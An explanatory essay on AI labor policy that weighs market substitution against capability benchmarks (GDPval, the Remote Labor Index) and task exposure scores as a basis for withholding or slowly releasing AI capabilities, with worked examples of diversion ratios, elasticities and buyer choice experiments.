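# Market substitution as a measure for deciding which AI capabilities to restrict or release slowly

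## The proposal and the economic terms behind it

Market substitution is the degree to which buyers use an AI model's output in place of a service they would otherwise have bought from a person. For example, a café owner might have a chatbot write the menu text they used to pay a copywriter for. One proposal in AI policy would use market substitution to decide which AI capabilities developers should withhold and which they should release slowly. This measure would replace capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, scored without regard to whether anyone would buy the result.

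The proposal combines two claims that can be accepted separately. The predictive claim is that substitution forecasts disruption, meaning the losses workers suffer while a labor market adjusts, better than benchmarks do. Data on jobs, pay and orders could disprove it. The policy claim is that developers or governments ought to base release decisions on substitution. Someone could accept the predictive claim and still want every model released at once, with public money going to the people who lose out. A union might want slow releases as a matter of fairness even if nobody could forecast disruption. If the predictive claim is false, though, the policy claim loses most of its justification, because developers would be slowing the wrong products.

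### Terms that are easy to confuse

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes two benchmarks that closely resemble real work but record no purchases. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that would take a worker on Upwork several days. In March 2026, the best AI agent matched the human standard on 4.17 percent of them. The gap between the two scores that spring is a reason not to judge the labor market by any single test. In both benchmarks, judges compared finished work, and no customer chose between a model and a person with money at stake.

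Substitutes are goods that people can easily use for the same purpose, and complements are goods that make each other more desirable. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) gives taxi and Uber rides as an example of substitutes and coffee and cream as an example of complements. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) defines the terms more precisely for workers, based on the price of AI. An AI system complements a group of workers if demand for their labor would rise when the system gets cheaper to use, and substitutes for them if demand would fall. If L is the demand for the group's labor and p is the price of the AI, a complement has dL/dp < 0 and a substitute has dL/dp > 0.

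Market substitution is narrower than the price definition because it concerns only what a buyer does with one order, while the price definition includes everything that follows, such as extra sales. The two can give opposite results. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) gives the example of the cash machine. In the 1970s and 1980s, bank customers withdrew cash from machines instead of from tellers, which is a clear case of substitution. Yet the numbers of branches and tellers both grew, and tellers moved from counting out cash to explaining the bank's services. Teller employment fell only later, as banking moved online.

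The tellers kept their jobs because an occupation consists of many tasks, and a machine that takes over one leaves the others. Partnership on AI asks assessors to weight a job's tasks by their importance to the final output and to look harder at any system that eliminates more than 10 percent of them, a threshold it sets by judgment. Sam Manning of the research organization GovAI points out in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* that tasks in a real job depend on one another, so a system that can do most of them one at a time may still be unable to do the job.

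Automation is AI doing a task in place of a person, while augmentation is AI helping a person do it. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics, a certified trade with median pay of $79,000 in the United States. One tool uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide workers so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could service a plane. The other reads diagnostic data and recommends tests to a trained mechanic, who decides what to do. A person does the repair in both cases, but the first tool makes the mechanic's training worthless and the second makes it more valuable. Both tools would need similar skill at diagnosing faults, so a benchmark of that skill could give them the same score.

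Augmentation does not guarantee that a tool is a complement either, because a tool that helps every worker who uses it can still eliminate some of their jobs if customers do not want much more of what they make. Klinova and Korinek consider a firm whose workers each produce 10 percent more per hour with AI. If the firm cannot sell more, it needs about 9 percent fewer hours of work. If it cuts its price in line with its costs, the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Where labor is the only cost and the elasticity is a constant ε, hours change by a factor of 1.1^(ε−1). They fall by about 5 percent at ε = 0.5, stay the same at ε = 1, and rise by 10 percent at ε = 2.

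Finally, disruption covers lost jobs, lower pay or rates, and fewer openings for beginners while the economy adjusts, whether or not employment falls for good. If a town loses its call center while a distant city gains as many software jobs, national employment is unchanged, but the people in the town have lost their incomes. The Congressional Research Service notes that past innovations often brought layoffs first and more, well-paying jobs later, though not necessarily for the same people. It also notes that research links such job losses to long-term damage to income, social ties and health. A firm that keeps all its staff but stops hiring juniors also causes disruption, though this would not appear in layoff counts.

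### Withholding a capability and releasing it slowly

A developer can restrict a capability by leaving the feature out or never shipping the model. It can release a capability slowly by using staged release, charging a high initial price, or limiting use. In a staged release, the developer opens a model or feature to users in steps and checks the effects before each one. A high initial price keeps human services competitive for longer. Partnership on AI lists license terms, vetting of customers and geofencing (blocking use by location) among the limits a developer can set, though it discusses them for places where workers have little legal protection, not for every market.

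Withholding a capability and releasing it slowly differ in how market substitution can be measured, as well as in severity. Purchases reveal market substitution, and nobody can buy a withheld product, so a rule for withholding has to rely on a forecast drawn from surveys or from similar products. A rule for slow release can rely partly on what buyers actually do. Manning similarly suggests that, since some companies get a model earlier than others, researchers could compare the two groups to estimate the effect on productivity and demand for labor. Both a staged release and an outright ban provide time, but only the staged release would also produce this evidence.

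Slowing down is also just one kind of response. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) uses the term "brakes" for measures that buy time by putting guardrails on automation. It also describes "steers" that influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" such as a stronger safety net, and "shifts" in the role of paid work. Anyone arguing for the policy claim has to show that a brake is better than a buffer, or at least a useful addition to one.

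### Where the idea comes from

The proposal combines ideas from several texts by economists and policy researchers who wanted AI developers to take responsibility for their effect on jobs. The earliest is Klinova and Korinek's paper.

Katya Klinova, then at the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, and the economist Anton Korinek observed that people treat a biased AI system as unacceptable but treat mass job loss from AI as if no one could control it. If developers may disrupt labor markets freely, workers must retrain and taxpayers must fund the safety net, whereas restricting developers shifts the burden to them. Klinova and Korinek compare job displacement to pollution, a cost that market prices leave out and that a responsible firm should limit even before a government taxes it. They propose seven questions for developers to use in evaluating a system's effect on labor demand throughout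 development, starting well before release, and they apply the questions to two cases.

| Effects | Question | Customer service chatbots | Driverless grocery delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which workers will the system displace, and where? | Support staff, with major centers in the US, India and the Philippines | Delivery workers, often on gig contracts; also households' unpaid shopping trips |
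| Direct | For which workers will it create demand, and where? | Engineers, sales staff and product managers, probably fewer and mostly with degrees | Similar jobs at the vehicle makers, plus "pickers" who assemble and load orders |
| Demand | Will lower prices or better quality raise sales, and with them hiring? | Somewhat, across the company | More deliveries and more pickers, but hardly more groceries |
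| Vertical | What happens along the supply chain? | Less office space and equipment, but more of other inputs if sales grow | Little |
| Horizontal | What happens to competitors' workers? | Rivals facing lower prices may cut staff | Fewer car sales and less use of public transport |
| Horizontal | What complementary activities suffer? | Little | Small vendors outside the stores may lose customers |
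| Reallocation | How will wages adjust? | Down for unskilled workers, up for AI engineers | The same, but milder, since many drivers can become pickers |

The procedure gives only the direction and rough size of effects. Klinova and Korinek concede that the later rounds of effects are very uncertain, and that a count of labor demand ignores job quality: replacing a million good jobs with 3.5 million precarious ones at equal pay would be hard to call a gain. As the table shows, a substitution measure would help answer the question of whom the system displaces and part of the question about competitors, but it would leave out extra sales, new jobs and wage adjustment. These omissions make it quicker to observe, but they are also the main reason to doubt that it forecasts disruption on its own.

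Partnership on AI turned the paper's approach into a Job Impact Assessment in 2023, with ten signals of opportunity and eighteen of risk. An assessor marks a signal as present if its likelihood is anything but zero. This low threshold helps prompt discussion, but it makes the assessment poor for ranking products because few useful systems could avoid every risk signal. Partnership on AI does not offer the assessment as a release rule, since a risk signal does not by itself mean that a developer should hold a system back. But it calls the lack of any effective mitigation a strong argument for changing the plans.

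*Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks*, an August 2023 Brookings commentary by two contributors to the guidelines, argues that this assessment fills a real gap. To the writers' knowledge, neither the AI impact assessments that standard-setters and international bodies were developing nor companies' "responsible AI" practices covered risks to labor demand. They considered the omission dangerous because incentives already encourage automation. US tax law favors spending on software over spending on labor, and barriers to migration make workers artificially scarce. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union that might push back. Developers' own choices therefore matter more than usual. In response to the objection that nobody can predict such effects well, the commentary argues that a hard question is still worth asking and that even uncertain predictions can identify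 the riskiest uses early.

That answer justifies investigating a product, but not yet delaying it. Klinova, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, acknowledges that robust methods for telling labor-complementing AI from labor-saving AI are hard to find. Manning comes to a similar conclusion about exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or perform. The predictive claim, if true, would in effect supply the missing method.

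Klinova and Bell make a version of the policy claim in *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*. They would require AI companies to measure and disclose how many jobs they create, eliminate, improve or worsen, so that regulators could reward products that complement workers and tax those that merely cut labor costs. They would use financial incentives rather than control release dates. Tying release dates to a measure of replacement goes further than any of these sources, including Anthropic's June 2026 economic policy framework.

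### Two imagined products

Suppose a company builds a model that reviews commercial contracts. On a test of clauses that lawyers have marked in advance, it finds 95 percent of the flaws, more than a typical junior lawyer. Law firms subscribe, but their clients want a licensed person to be responsible for the advice, so a lawyer still reviews every contract, using the model's notes. Clients who would have bought 1,000 reviews without the model still buy 1,000 from lawyers.

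Another company sells a podcast transcription tool that ranks in the middle for accuracy. It gets one word in twelve wrong and misspells names, but it costs a dollar an episode, while a freelancer charges sixty. Of 1,000 episodes whose makers would otherwise have paid a freelancer, makers use the tool for 700, because few listeners read the transcripts and no one sues over a misspelled name.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool must be nearly flawless to be useful, while a tool that assists an expert need not be. This holds for the contracts but not for the podcasts, because it depends on how much an error harms the buyer. Where errors do little harm, even a mediocre product can put a trade's workers out of their jobs. Self-checkout is a familiar case. In Tawil's stylized version, four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers, so output per worker rises and employment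 falls.

Client orders would also miss some substitution. If the law firms later find that two juniors can do the work of three, the change won't appear on clients' invoices, so the measure would have to treat the firm as the buyer and juniors' time as the service. Still, on the first year's evidence, a developer going by test scores would hold back the contract model and start selling the transcription tool immediately, while one going by substitution would do the reverse.

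## What capability benchmarks and exposure scores measure

The imagined contract model found 95 percent of the flaws on an exam, a test with questions and right answers set in advance and a score based on how many the model gets right. Many of the best-known capability benchmarks are exams. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam collects questions near the limit of what specialists know. A developer can run an exam cheaply, before anyone outside the company has used the model. But nobody would pay for an answer that the examiner already has, so exams are also the measure furthest from the market.

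In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam among models working without tools, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. But that summer it completed only 16.1 percent of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, and the answer is usually a line of text, while a freelance client may want a video or a set of floor plans that fits files they have already sent.

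### Exposure scores

Exposure scores are based on the tasks people do at work. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the set that most later studies use. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, including Sam Manning, now of GovAI. The paper assessed whether a large language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, at equal quality. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

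A task gets the label E0 if the model saves little time or lowers the quality, and E1 if the model alone, in something like ChatGPT, halves the time. E2 means that saving would need extra software built on top of the model. E3 covers tasks that need image capabilities, and the analysis merges it with E2. The authors labeled the tasks along with contractors who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4 labeled them separately.

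An occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with the tasks O\*NET calls "core" counting double. The formula is e₁ + δ·e₂, where e₁ is the weighted share of E1 tasks, e₂ is the weighted share of E2 tasks, which need more than the model alone, and δ is the fraction of e₂ that counts toward the score. Suppose a job has four core tasks and two minor ones, for a total weight of ten. If one core task and one minor task are E1, two core tasks are E2, and the rest are E0, then e₁ is 0.3 and e₂ is 0.4. The job is 30, 50 or 70 percent exposed when δ is 0, ½ or 1. Eloundou and colleagues calculated all three versions, and the choice of δ changes the result for the whole workforce just as much.

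| Version | Credit for tasks that need extra software (δ) | US workers with more than half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 3% |
| β | ½ | 19% |
| ζ | 1 | up to 49% |

The headline estimate by Eloundou and colleagues, that 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 percent have at least half, uses the middle version of the exposure score. It describes what was technically feasible. They did not forecast when firms would adopt the software, much of which did not exist yet, and they deliberately defined exposure to include both augmentation and automation.

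The scores also become less reliable as people apply them further from their original setting. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Cohere's research lab, groups the problems by time, place and the concept of a task. The labels describe models from early 2023. Since then, frontier models have gained about 26 percent on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and work that once needed custom software may now need only a general-purpose agent.

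The task list is also American, so researchers who studied chatbot use in Denmark had to leave out occupations without a clean match in the US classification. O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who prepare training data for AI models. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that their 50 percent threshold was somewhat arbitrary. A British index, in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), lowers the threshold to a 25 percent time saving beyond what existing office tools provide. By 2023/24 nearly all UK jobs had some exposure on this measure, but only a minority were highly exposed.

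The most serious problem with exposure scores is the assumption that a job is a list of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis would be largely invalid if this assumption failed. They also found that barbers scored as fairly exposed, which they attributed to not weighting tasks by importance. Presumably record keeping counted for too much relative to cutting hair. Lund and colleagues add that a task list omits judgment, trust and relationships with customers, which are often what buyers pay a person for.

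#### Asking a model what models can do

Exposure scores depend on which model assigns them, so rerunning the exercise with a newer model is not an easy fix for old scores. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compares scores from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, using the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, and agreement on labels was as low as 57 percent. Yin reported in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that, depending on the model, between 14 and 51 percent of the average job's tasks were exposed, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3 to 51 percent.

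Some of the gap probably reflects real progress, because newer models' training data covers newer capabilities. But the models also seem to interpret the question differently. Claude rated factory supervisors and chief executives as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low, according to the *Financial Times* newsletter *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent. With the same employment data, the estimated effect of AI on employment was weakly negative using the original scores and weakly positive using Gemini's. A regulator who relied on one model's scores could therefore have found either harm or benefit, depending on the model.

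Yin and colleagues call the method circular because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. When researchers rerun an old rubric with a new model, both AI's abilities and the rater's interpretation of the question change, and it is impossible to tell from the new score how much each contributed.

Even a single model can label the same task differently. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied only the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's answers are, and more than 20 percent of the task labels changed. When they also gave the model news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, the figure fell below 1.6 percent.

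A different rubric can also reduce disagreement between models. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated nearly 18,000 tasks under a rubric with a separate gate for physical work, and their average occupation scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. The 3.6-fold gap is therefore partly due to one rubric and doesn't apply to every use of models as raters. The agreement is still weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

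Better ratings would not settle the value of δ, the credit given to software that nobody has built. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel et al., 2026) had seven models rate every task. With δ at ½, the paper's index, adjusted to match recorded use of Claude, had fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores, and with δ at 0 it had more. The paper concludes that no data can settle the choice of δ.

Exposure scores are also of limited use for release decisions because they rate occupations, not products. The hypothetical contract reviewer and transcription tool would each need their own rating, and even then the rubric would measure only the time they save.

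### Tests built from real work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid this guesswork by having models do the work. For GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the product the professional made in response. An expert needs about seven hours per task on average to complete the work.

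Judges from the same occupation see the request and rank the unlabeled work. A model passes if its work ranks as good as or better than the professional's. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, passed 47.6 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 later reached 83 percent. Judges agreed with one another in only 71 percent of comparisons, and they may sometimes have recognized a model's work, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

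Some work that fails on GDPval could still sell in a real market. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They called about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A customer with a small budget might buy the merely acceptable work.

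GDPval's cost analysis shows how much depends on checking. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job personally if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

C = M + R + (1 − w)·H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, w the model's win rate, and H the cost of the expert doing the whole task. On average H was $361 and R was $86. For GPT-5, M was about 76 cents and w was 0.39, so C is about $307. The model's own work was 474 times cheaper than the expert's, but the whole procedure was only 1.18 times cheaper. Below a win rate of about 24 percent, trying the model first costs more than ignoring it, which was the case for GPT-4o at 12.5 percent. And if a model won every time, the bill would still be $87, nearly all of it for the review.

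Buyers who can skip the review, as the imagined podcast makers could, pay only for the model, which here costs less than a dollar. The saving therefore depends heavily on how much checking a buyer thinks the work needs, which a win rate does not measure. The calculation somewhat understates the saving because professionals' work often needs a review too, but it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes by the model, which would reduce the saving.

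The Remote Labor Index is closer to the market because its tasks come mainly from jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After filtering, and with some projects added from other sources, the index has 240 projects worth about $144,000 in total. Each includes the brief, the input files, the finished human work and the price. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours.

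Three people compare each AI attempt with the freelancer's version, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be something that "a reasonable client" would accept as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. The agents often made crude errors, such as submitting corrupted files, making an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, or changing a house's appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, images such as logos and advertisements, report writing, and code for interactive charts.

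The pass rate has risen quickly since then. It was 4.17 percent in March 2026 and 16.1 percent that summer, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent. Better models explain only part of the increase. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety also gave the models in its summer update stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its files. A release rule based on such a score would therefore have to specify both the model and the software around it.

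The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time in 2025, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and close calls should be much more common at a pass rate of 41.3 percent.

The index also reports results by dollar value. Manus passed 2.5 percent of the projects but only 1.2 percent of their total value, $1,720 of $143,991, so its successes were mostly on cheap jobs. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the cost of all 240 projects would fall if every client used the cheapest acceptable version, human or AI. It is the closest measure to a market price in any of these benchmarks, but it assumes that clients switch as soon as a cheaper acceptable version exists, while market substitution is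 the share of clients who actually switch.

### What a pass leaves out

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out jobs done in a team and jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring. GDPval's requests are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In the Epoch AI report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

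Price can make buyers more or less likely to choose the AI's work than its pass rate suggests. Judges would reject a logo slightly worse than a $200 one even if it cost $2, though plenty of café owners would prefer it. But the cheap version may end up expensive for a client who has to inspect every result. By the formula above, trying the AI first on a $200 project, with a 41.3 percent chance of passing, saves money only if running it and checking the result together cost less than about $83. Delay would lower that limit.

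Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index can spot defects more easily than a client can, because they see the freelancer's finished version beside the AI's. A client also cannot know in advance whether their project is among the 41 percent, so they may prefer a freelancer with good reviews who will fix mistakes.

A pass on either benchmark counts the same whether or not the buyer needs a licensed person to hold liable, as the clients of the imagined law firms did.

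A pass also doesn't establish that anyone has switched. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they argue for testing capability directly because adoption data arrive late. This is an advantage for release decisions, since a developer can run GDPval before launch. But the delay between a capable product and a changed market varies so much that a benchmark is less useful for forecasting disruption. Before launch, a developer with a high score knows that buyers could switch, but how many will, and how soon, depends partly on the price and terms the developer has yet to set.

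## How to measure whether AI output replaces a human service

Economists measure how readily customers switch between products, and antitrust regulators use the same methods to judge how closely two merging companies compete. These methods can also measure how often buyers use AI instead of a person. Because they are based on what people buy, they reflect prices and the work of checking AI output, which benchmarks leave out.

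### Elasticities and diversion ratios

Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in demand for one service when the price of another rises by one percent. For an AI tool a and a human service h, it is

(Δqₐ / qₐ) ÷ (Δpₕ / pₕ)

where q is the quantity sold, p is the price and Δ is the change in either. The result is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The diversion ratio is simpler. Of the customers one service loses, it is the share that goes to a particular rival:

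D = Δqₐ ÷ (−Δqₕ)

Suppose a 10 percent rise in the price of commissioned drawings cuts orders from 1,000 to 800. If 120 of the 200 lost orders go to an AI tool, the diversion ratio is 120/200, or 60 percent. The clients who would have placed the other 80 orders may use stock images, draw something themselves or go without.

The cross-price elasticity in this example depends on how many images the AI tool was already selling.

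| | Small AI tool | Popular AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Images sold before the price rise | 400 | 10,000 |
| Images sold after it | 520 | 10,120 |
| Increase | 30% | 1.2% |
| Cross-price elasticity | 3 | 0.12 |
| Diversion ratio | 60% | 60% |

Illustrators lose the same 120 orders to either tool, but the elasticity is 25 times higher for the small one. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, give a similar example, in which more customers switch to a product with a cross-price elasticity of 0.01 and 35 percent of the market than to one with an elasticity of 0.03 and 10 percent. The two measures are linked by

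D = −(cross-price elasticity ÷ own-price elasticity) × (qₐ ÷ qₕ)

where the own-price elasticity is the percentage change in orders for the drawings themselves when their price rises by one percent, here −2. For the popular tool this gives (0.12 ÷ 2) × 10 = 0.6. A regulator who ranked AI tools by cross-price elasticity alone could end up least worried about the most popular ones.

A diversion ratio can also be negative. *Nonparametric mixed logit model with market-level parameters estimated from market share data* (2023) models how travelers choose between driving, transit and on-demand cars, and treats two modes with a negative ratio as complements. For drawings, a negative ratio would mean that clients who stop commissioning illustrators also use the AI tool less, perhaps because they had used it to sketch ideas for the illustrator.

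The ratio also depends on why customers leave. A small price rise drives away only the most price-sensitive customers, while closing a shop drives away every customer, and the two groups may have different second choices. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed, because it is hard to find enough people who would switch over a price rise. In Conlon and Mortimer's car data, this kind of question understated by around 30 percent the share of buyers who would leave the market altogether after a small price change. Withholding an AI tool is like closing the shop, while a high initial price drives away only some users, so an estimate of one effect may be wrong for the other.

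Without better data, a common shortcut is to assume that departing customers spread across the remaining products in proportion to market share. If commissions made up 20 percent of the pictures that small businesses buy and AI tools 30 percent, the diversion ratio from commissions to AI tools would be 30/80, or 37.5 percent, well below the 60 percent in the example. The shortcut can't be used for a product that hasn't launched, since it has no market share.

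#### When a firm uses both

Firms often use people and AI together. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they change the mix when the relative price changes. It comes from the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES function:

Y = (α·L^r + (1 − α)·A^r)^(1/r), with σ = 1/(1 − r)

Y is the firm's output, L is hours of labor, A is the amount of AI work and α sets how much labor counts. If an hour of labor costs w and a unit of AI work costs p, the cheapest mix is

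A/L = ((1 − α)/α)^σ × (w/p)^σ

If the price of AI halves, the amount of AI a firm uses per hour of labor rises by a factor of 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. The factor is 1.4 when σ = 0.5, meaning AI and labor are hard to swap, and 8 when σ = 3. As σ approaches zero, the firm needs them in fixed proportions, and as it approaches infinity, the firm uses whichever is cheaper.

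Cheaper production can raise sales, so a high σ does not always mean fewer hours of work. If wages stay the same and the firm passes its savings on to customers, a 1 percent fall in the price of AI changes hours by about s·(ε − σ) percent, where s is AI's share of costs and ε is the price elasticity of demand for the product. With s = 0.1 and σ = 3, a 10 percent fall in the price of AI cuts hours by about 2 percent if ε = 1 and raises them by about 1 percent if ε = 4. AI is therefore a substitute for labor, in Partnership on AI's sense, only when σ is larger than ε.

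Estimating σ for AI is hard. Many firms pay a flat subscription, so there is no price per unit to put into the formula. A better model at the same list price also acts like a price cut, but one that doesn't appear on invoices. An estimate from one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

### New demand and diverted demand

Suppose an AI tool makes 10,000 images in a year, while commissions for illustrators fall from 1,000 to 700. If the tool caused the whole fall, and one AI image replaced each lost commission, then only 3 percent of the AI images replaced a commission, but illustrators lost 30 percent of their commissions. Both figures are accurate, so an AI company could cite the first while an illustrators' union cites the second.

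The 3 percent is also a diversion ratio, but from the tool to the illustrators. If the tool disappeared, 300 of its 10,000 images would become commissions again. To get from there to the illustrators' loss, multiply by the relative size of the two markets:

0.03 × (10,000 ÷ 1,000) = 0.30

The 30 percent figure measures market substitution because it counts the orders that buyers would otherwise have placed with a person. The 3 percent figure, the share of generated images that replaced commissions, would be a poor basis for a release rule. If users made another 90,000 pictures for fun, it would fall to 0.3 percent, but illustrators would not regain any work. It also depends on whether discarded versions are counted. If each client generated ten versions before choosing one, counting them all would give 3,000 images, or 30 percent of the total, although illustrators would lose the same amount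 of work.

Some of the other 9,700 images divert demand from elsewhere, as when a shop stops buying stock photos. Others meet new demand, for pictures that nobody would have made or bought without the tool, such as a dragon on a teacher's worksheet. To separate the two, researchers need to know what each user would otherwise have done. Copyright law's market tests raise the same question.

Records of AI use rarely show whether the output replaced a human service. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users and found that 16.8 percent of work-related messages were about tasks associated with another occupation. One of its examples is a small-business owner who drafts copy and reviews a contract. Some owners would otherwise have paid a copywriter or a lawyer, and others would have written the copy themselves and signed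 the contract unread, but their messages look the same.

Commissions fell 30 percent, from 1,000 to 700, but the share the tool replaced also depends on how many there would have been without it. If commissions would have grown to 1,100, the tool replaced 400 of them, or 36 percent. If the market was already shrinking and commissions would have fallen to 900, it replaced 200, or 22 percent. Most of the difficulty in measuring substitution is in estimating how many commissions there would have been without the tool.

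### Sources of data

Freelance platforms record both prices and volumes, and both are needed because freelancers may keep their orders only by cutting their rates. But if AI takes over the $20 jobs and leaves the $500 ones, the average price rises though no freelancer earns more. Illustrators also raise their rates when demand is high, so a simple comparison of prices and orders could make higher prices appear to attract clients. Conlon and Mortimer's method for estimating diversion from observed prices requires price changes unrelated to buyers' preferences, and such changes are rare on a platform.

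Researchers often compare types of work that are more and less exposed to AI. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) describes a study by Demirci and colleagues in which postings for automation-prone jobs fell relative to manual-intensive ones after ChatGPT's release. This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. If copywriters who lose work start offering web design, they may also push down earnings in the comparison group, which hides part of the effect.

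Platforms cover only a small part of the labor market, mostly short contracts with individuals, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that this makes the findings hard to generalize. A platform may also be biased when it interprets its own data. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* calls substitution "real, but limited and transitional", and Upwork has an interest in clients believing that.

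#### Staggered launches

Manning suggested comparing companies that get a model early with those that get it later, and the same comparison works for groups of buyers. Suppose an image feature launches in Canada in March and in Australia in September. By August, monthly orders from Canadian clients have fallen from 1,000 to 850, and orders from Australian clients from 1,000 to 950. The difference-in-differences estimate of the feature's effect is a loss of (1,000 − 850) − (1,000 − 950) = 100 monthly orders, or 10 percent.

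The estimate is biased if the developer launched first where it expected the most customers. Choosing the launch markets at random would avoid this. The estimate can also be too high because illustrators sell across borders. If illustrators who lose Canadian clients cut their prices for everyone, Australian clients order more than they otherwise would, which widens the gap between the two countries. The comparison ends when Australia gets the feature, so it misses clients who take more than six months to change their habits.

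#### Blind buyer choice experiments

A buyer choice experiment can test a product before launch. Researchers recruit people who have recently paid for a service and show them finished work that fits a brief like their own, some made by people and some by AI, with a price on each. In a blind version, participants do not know which is which. Participants can choose a piece of work or buy nothing. They receive what they choose and pay for it out of their participation fee, so a careless answer costs them money. The researchers vary the prices at random, which lets them separate the effect of price from other factors. This is hard to do with platform data.

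GDPval's judges also ranked unlabeled work, but without prices. A common way to analyze the choices is a logit model:

share choosing AI = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v + b·g))

Here g is how many dollars cheaper the AI version is, b is buyers' sensitivity to price, and v is the appeal of the AI version at equal prices. If 30 percent of buyers choose the AI logo when both cost the same, v is about −0.85. With b = 0.01, buyers split evenly when the AI logo is $85 cheaper. If a designer charges $200 and the AI version costs $2, 76 percent choose the AI logo, even though most would choose the designer's at equal prices.

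Researchers can measure new demand by removing the AI option and asking the people who chose it to choose again. Those who now buy nothing represent new demand, while those who now pay the designer represent demand that the AI tool diverted from human work. The share who choose the designer is the diversion ratio from the AI tool to the designer.

The main bias in a blind test is that it overstates substitution among buyers who care whether a person made the work, since in a real market they may know or ask. Researchers can measure this bias by showing the labels to a second group. The experiment also leaves out the effort of buying, because a client who uses an AI tool has to write prompts and reject bad versions, while one who hires a designer has to find one and wait. Showing only the best of many AI attempts overstates what an ordinary customer would get. The results also apply only to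 the kind of buyers who took part, so a test on hobbyists gives little evidence about publishers.

#### Usage logs

AI companies know more than anyone about how people use their products. The data behind OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) cover 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can use them to see where use is growing and can match them to other economic data. But usage logs record only what users did with the tool. In the illustration example, they would include the 10,000 images but not the 300 lost commissions. OpenAI's data also cover only consumers' use of one company's product, and OpenAI decides what to publish.

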